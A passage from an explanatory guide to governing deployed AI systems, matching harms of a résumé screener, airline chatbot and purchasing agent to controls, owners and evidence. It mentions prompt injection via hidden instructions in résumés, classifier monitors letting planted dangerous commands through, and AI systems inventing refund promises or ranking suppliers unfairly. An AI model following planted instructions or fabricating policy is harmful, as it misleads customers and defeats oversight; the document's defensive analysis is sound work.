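|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screener: unequal selection rates | Bias test before release | Quarterly count of final decisions by group | Rates and sample sizes, against a limit set in advance | Head of recruitment | New model, prompt or threshold |
| Screener: qualified person rejected | Human review on appeal | Human review of a random sample of rejections | Share of planted errors found | Head of recruitment | A rise in mistakes in the sample |
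| Screener: score depends on the applicant's writing tool | Data governance: no cover letters in the score | Bias test on rewritten résumés | Small differences in score between versions | Head of recruitment | New scoring model |
| Screener: hidden instructions | Runtime control: read visible text only | Human review of the shortlist | Planted instructions do not raise the score | Head of IT security | New file format |
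| Chatbot: invented refund rule | Runtime control: approved text | Human review of a weekly sample | Share of sampled answers that match the policy | Head of customer service | New model or refund policy |
| Chatbot: another customer's record | Data governance: limits on reading | Runtime filter | Test accounts cannot obtain each other's records | Head of IT security | New data source |
| Chatbot: worse answers in some dialects | Bias test with rewritten questions | Human review of abandoned conversations | Error rates by dialect | Head of customer service | New model or market |
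| Agent: order to an unapproved vendor | Runtime check of the vendor's ID | Permissions: no tool for adding vendors | Test orders refused, and a signed record of each check | Head of procurement | New way to add a vendor |
| Agent: purchase above €5,000 without approval | Runtime gate | Human review of the order | Test orders held, and an approval record for each real one | Head of finance | New limit, or many orders just below it |
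| Agent: unfair supplier ranking | Audit | Ranking design, and human review of exceptions | Choices stay the same when names and positions change | Head of procurement | New model, or a supplier's complaint |
| Agent: poor price | Audit of agreed prices | Human approval of large deals | Prices compared with past contracts | Head of finance | New model provider |

Four of these entries are open to dispute.

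The airline could have a person approve every refund answer. If 40,000 conversations a year concern refunds and each check takes two minutes, this would take about 1,333 hours and cost roughly $26,700 at $20 an hour. If one answer in 1,000 contained an invented promise and each cost as much as Air Canada's, honouring all forty would cost about $19,300. Correcting errors afterwards is cheaper for the airline, but only because customers who never complain bear their own losses. Displaying approved text would protect those customers too.

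The €5,000 gate could count as human review, since a person makes the decision. The table lists the gate as the main control because without it the agent could place the order before anyone looked. The quality of the review still matters, since the approval records would be complete even if the manager approved every order without checking it.

The company could turn fair ranking into a runtime rule that software could enforce exactly, such as always choosing the cheapest quote that meets the specification. But Koch warns about controls that narrow a broad requirement into a misleading shortcut, and this rule would exclude a supplier that charges 1% more and delivers on time. It might be suitable for buying printer paper, but it would be a poor way to choose a maintenance contractor.

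Leaving out cover letters can also disadvantage career changers, who may use the letter to explain experience that the résumé doesn't make clear. An employer that values such explanations could keep the letters for recruiters to read and exclude them only from the automatic score, though this would not help anyone who scores below 70.

### When a second control helps

Each row of the table has two controls, but two catch rates do not reveal how much harm gets past both. Suppose 1,000 harmful events occur, and one control catches 80% of them and another 70%. The first lets 200 through. If the two fail independently, the second catches 70% of those 200, and the number left is:

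1,000 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 60

The result can be much better or worse if the failures are related:

| How the failures are related | Caught by the second control, out of the 200 | Events that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 140 | 60 |
| The second misses everything the first missed | 0 | 200 |
| The second catches everything the first missed | 200 | 0 |

In all three cases, the second control catches 700 of the original 1,000 events when tested alone. To find out which case applies, the organisation has to test the second control on events the first one missed.

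Controls are more likely to complement each other if they rely on different information. The airline's limits on reading depend on who has logged in, while its filter depends on the words in the answer, so a mistake in one won't necessarily affect the other. But two language models that read the same conversation may well make the same mistake.

A weak second control adds little even when it fails independently of the first. At the rates in Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the classifier would let through 110 of 1,000 dangerous commands, and adding human reviewers like the testers would reduce that only to about 95.

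A control that cannot detect a harm adds no protection against it. If 60 leaked records get past the airline's two controls, adding a bias test will not reduce that number. Extra controls also cause false alarms. Two independent checks that each wrongly stop 1% of harmless actions will together stop about 2% of them.

### What organisations did after failures

It would help to know which controls have worked in practice. Popchanovska and colleagues collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from three public databases, including one run by the OECD. They used the language model GPT-5-mini to extract the actions each article reported, and obtained usable results from 6,893 of them.

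The model then gave each article up to five of 32 labels. Twenty-three were the subcategories in the MIT catalogue of controls, and the researchers added the other nine because many of the responses didn't fit any of those subcategories. The researchers checked 300 of the classified texts by hand.

The model assigned 23,994 labels, of which 9,629 (40%) belonged to the new subcategories. These include switching off a feature, pausing a system in one region, going to court, paying compensation, investigating the failure, supporting the people affected and issuing a denial. After a report of disturbing videos on the YouTube Kids app, for example, YouTube apologised, removed more than 50 channels and stopped running advertisements on over 3.5 million videos.

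The paper's summary reports a 67% increase in the catalogue's coverage. This figure is the number of new labels divided by the 14,365 that fitted the old subcategories, not a success rate. The number of subcategories rose by only 39%, from 23 to 32.

Despite the question in its title, the study does not measure whether any response worked. That would require comparing how often the harm happened again after similar failures that led to different responses. An organisation may choose a response because it is cheap, quick or visible, so how often a response is used does not show whether it works. Denial is the clearest example, since it can be common without repairing anything.

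News coverage also distorts the counts, because journalists prefer dramatic failures and several articles may describe the same one. The list is still useful for planning because it includes actions that an organisation may need at short notice. The airline should decide in advance who can switch off the chatbot and how customers will get help while it is off.

### Start with the harm or with the actor

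The three systems so far have controls that their deployers can apply. Two recent works partly disagree about whether governance should focus on such controls.

An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University separates harms, which have happened to people, from hazards, which make future harm more likely. It argues that people may be no safer even if every company reduces the hazards in its own component. Similarly, after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but weak public services and crumbling infrastructure had contributed to the deaths along with the broken levees.

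The essay therefore proposes starting with the people who are hurt and working backwards through everything that contributes to the harm, including staff training, company procedures and the law. For sexual images made without consent, it describes commitments by model developers, payment companies, a search engine and a code-sharing site. It also recommends that organisations that work with victims help decide what counts as abuse, because companies lack the independence to decide alone.

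The Institute for Law & AI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a guide for lawmakers, also begins with the harm but puts more weight on finding the actor best placed to prevent it. It lists seven groups of actors, from chip makers to end users. One of its principles, taken from accident law, is that responsibility should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply and effectively.

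The guide accepts that people will disagree about who should act to prevent a harm. If a chatbot gives false medical information, the developer could have made the model more cautious, the deployer could have added warnings, a platform could have labelled the answer and the user could have checked it. The guide suggests intervening early in the chain for harms that anyone can recognise without context, such as child sexual abuse material. Harms that depend on context are easier to address close to the user, though somebody then has to monitor each use.

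In the airline example, the airline is fairly clearly the least-cost avoider, because only it knows its current refund policy and it can display the text at little cost. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay adds measures unrelated to the chatbot, such as a simpler refund policy and staff with the authority to correct a mistake. Customers might benefit more from these than from a better filter.

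The two approaches differ more on unfair supplier ranking. The agent's developer may be able to fix the preference once for all its customers, which makes it a good candidate for least-cost avoider. But the developer loses nothing when a small supplier misses out on an order, and the buyer may not notice. The essay's call for outside involvement is therefore stronger here. The company could let suppliers or their trade association see the results of the name-swapping test.

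A deployer can use the essay to identify the harms and the guide to identify the owners. Working out every social cause of a harm is too much for a small company, but the essay recommends only that deployers deal with the harms of their own uses, while governments map the wider system.

### Gaps between teams

If a different team handles each row of a table like the one above, there may be no team responsible for a harm that spans several rows. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay makes a similar objection to rules that let each company examine only its own component.

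Suppose a fraudster emails the accounts department asking it to add a new vendor, and a clerk adds the vendor to the approved list without checking. The purchasing agent then receives an attractive quote from that vendor and orders goods for €4,000. The runtime check passes because the vendor is on the list, and the approval gate doesn't apply because the amount is under €5,000. Procurement owns the check, finance owns the gate and IT security owns the agent's credentials. All three controls work as designed, but nobody owns the process for adding vendors to the list.

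One person must be responsible for the whole table. The row owners still run their controls, while this person looks for harms that no row covers and has the authority to pause the system. A practical way to find these gaps is to trace a hypothetical event, such as a fraudulent quote, from start to finish and ask who would notice it at each step.

That person could become a bottleneck, and is unlikely to understand discrimination law, security and procurement equally well. They need time for the job and access to specialists. They also have no authority over the model's supplier, so the contract should name someone at the supplier who must report changes. Otherwise a new version could mean that half the rows need reassessing without anyone at the company knowing.

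### Signs of a mismatch

A mismatch occurs when somebody offers evidence about one harm as proof that a system is safe from another. An assessor can detect this by imagining that the harm has happened and asking whether the evidence would look different. If the purchasing agent had favoured one supplier for a year, its action logs would be just as complete as if it had been fair.

| Evidence offered | Claim it cannot support | Better evidence |
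|---|---|---|
| A bias audit | The screener is secure | Results of tests with hidden instructions |
| Complete action logs | The agent ranks suppliers fairly | Choices before and after swapping suppliers' names |
| Résumés without names | The screener cannot favour an ethnic group | Selection rates by group |
| A recruiter's approval of each rejection | Men and women have equal chances | Final decisions counted by sex |
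| An instruction to ignore the order of quotes | The order has no effect | The same quotes in several orders |
| Compliance with a management standard | The agent cannot overspend | A test order above €5,000 that the gate holds |
| A record that the guardrail ran | The agent is safe | Share of planted harmful actions that it stopped |

The last two rows follow Koch's points that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent has no meaningful runtime controls, and that proof that a guardrail ran does not show that it made the right decision.

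Evidence can also be of the right kind but come from the wrong system, for example when the supplier ran a bias test on last year's version or with a different prompt.
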